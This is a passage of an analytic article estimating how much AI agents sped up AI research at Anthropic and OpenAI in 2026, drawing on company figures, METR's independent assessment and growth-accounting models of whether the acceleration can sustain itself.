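The project is finished 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the remaining 12 days would limit the speed-up to 1.67, because the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed-up of the whole (Amdahl's law). Anthropic has already run into this limit because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the extra code doubled the review time in the example, the speed-up would fall to 1.35.

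The effect on capability is smaller again. With training compute growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, algorithms account for about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress becomes 1.56 times as fast and compute growth doesn't change, capability scores rise

$$0.59 + 0.41 \times 1.56 \approx 1.23$$

times as fast. Agents could therefore write nearly all the code, ten times faster than people did, and speed up capability progress by less than a quarter.

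The example may be too pessimistic, since a researcher can work on other projects during a training run. Total output would then rise further, until the laboratory ran short of chips or of people to judge the results.

### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra work is also worth less than the time people would have needed to do it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The supervising engineer thought these would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done otherwise, so it didn't save the company four years of research time.

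The largest measured speed-ups come from tasks with fixed goals. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. These figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic's research moves.

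Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the next steps proposed by the researcher and the model. It judged the best model's proposal better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the test shows improvement between models but not whether Claude has better judgement than researchers.

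Employees' estimates of their own productivity are closer to what an analyst needs, but less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce around four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had strong reservations about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research in which people struggled to answer such surveys accurately. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4–2×, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

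In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

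Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 research tasks in its internal records from July 2026, sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated the level of automation. An error in how Claude assesses its own role could therefore affect both steps.

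The index also can't be converted into a speed-up. If the 26% were a share of working time, and people no longer spent any time on those tasks, they would finish all their work 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller because people still supervise those tasks, or larger because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

Anthropic made a more direct judgement in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September. It found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. That does not rule out a smaller but still substantial effect, and thezvi reports that the card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5×.

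### OpenAI's figures

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An eight-hour agent-workday might contain very useful work or several failed attempts. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

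Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research output, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so not all of the increase is due to agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures have grown, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

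Compute may already limit how much AI agents can speed up research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently already had other uses for the chips, which suggests that more agents alone wouldn't have let them run many more experiments.

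Epoch AI's July 2026 study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that the share of very-high-effort days rose from about 2% to about 8%. This could mean a fairly small rise in total output. If such a day produced five times as much as any other, average output would have risen by 22%. Codex is a software product, so writing its code faster is only indirect evidence about research on training methods.

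According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, almost all the evidence about automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. The companies choose what to measure and publish, and Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 workdays.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The most informative evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

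METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI assistance therefore probably didn't start the acceleration.

The 80% figure helps to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's finding of no doubling due to AI. If scores now rise 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast. AI would then be multiplying the pace by

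$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

This is well short of a doubling and close to the system card's reported minimum of 1.5. But the uncertainty is large enough to allow a doubling, and thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

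The estimate also varies with the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The growth accounting used earlier shows how much this matters for algorithmic progress. The table assumes that compute grows 5× a year throughout and that efficiency originally grew 3× a year:

| Speed-up in scores | Efficiency growth needed |
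|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9× a year |
| 1.4 | 8.9× |
| 1.9 | 34× |
| 2.9 | about 515× |

The lowest estimate implies that algorithmic progress has accelerated only slightly, and the highest is hard to believe. METR warns that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because most of their tasks have answers that are easy to check, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

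Employees' estimates of their own productivity had risen much more than the scores. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The pace of progress has only about doubled, as one would expect if many parts of research don't get faster, though the employees may also have overestimated their gains.

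METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't assess this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that some of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

An acceleration caused by AI labour can still fade. In the central case of Cunningham and colleagues, where the returns to research, $r$, are 1, it sustains itself only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. This threshold is the inverse of 6.5, the number of ECI points that an increase in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) adds. To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more.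 They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at first and a fourfold productivity gain by the end, the figure from Anthropic's survey. Spread over 16 points, this gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% a point. To see what this means, suppose efficiency doubles. The ECI then rises by about 4.5 points, and research effort by about 48%. But with $r$ at 1, effort has to double for efficiency to double again, so the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. At 15% a point, the same 4.5 points would double research effort.

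Each input has a weakness. A higher $r$ would lower the threshold, possibly to below 9%. The 6.5 comes from a comparison across models, and it probably overstates the effect of compute because models with more compute often have better algorithms too. A value of 5 would raise the threshold to 20%. The calculation also assumes that compute and algorithms affect the score equally.

The productivity gain is even less certain. The survey covered Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gain up to a different model, Opus 4.8. The assumed starting point may also be too high, because a 2025 METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced developers. If AI reduced output by 20% at the starting point, the estimate would rise from 9% to 10% per point.

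The strongest reason to think the 9% is too high is that the survey measures people's output, while the threshold concerns all research effort, including experimental compute. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful with each generation, so the latest models could add more per ECI point. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model, which would be a gain of more than 15% a point if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. If labour again has a weight of one third, the newer model would have to score less than 1.5 points higher for the gain to exceed 15% a point.

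Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of training but not another. Suppose two necessary computations each use half of the total compute, and AI makes the first ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45%, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain. Further improvements to the first computation can never raise the gain above twofold, so progress stalls unless AI also improves the second. AI probably helps most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

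Their calculation also leaves out revenue from better models, which companies can spend on more chips and data. That spending could keep progress accelerating even if the feedback through research is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the errors run in opposite directions, the comparison of 9% with 15% is only weak evidence that feedback remains below the threshold.

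### Whether the pace is still rising

Ramez Naam thinks the evidence shows that progress has not kept accelerating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that AI building AI has sped up progress since the summer of 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September he also called for a broader slowdown of AI development.

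Public ECI scores rose at a steady rate up to August, which supports Naam, because AI systems that are increasingly capable of research should eventually make the scores rise faster. METR's evidence supports Amodei, but only for Anthropic, and it relies partly on internal models whose training finished between July and October. Naam could be right about the public frontier up to the summer, and Amodei could be right about Anthropic since then.

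It is too early to tell from public scores whether AI systems' own research work has sped up progress. In mid-August, the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval was 5.4 points above its trend line. If the frontier's growth had doubled at the beginning of July, from 15 points a year to 30, it would have taken more than four months to rise above that interval, even if companies had released every model as soon as they finished training it.

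METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The observed pace is also several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapidly automated AI research, by thezvi's estimate. That comparison depends on the twofold estimate for Anthropic and would be less striking with METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other companies.

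On the day METR published its report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat. The most useful addition would be separate yearly figures for human labour, experimental compute and AI labour, along with scores for every model, released or not. Analysts could then check whether progress speeds up when AI labour grows and the other inputs don't.
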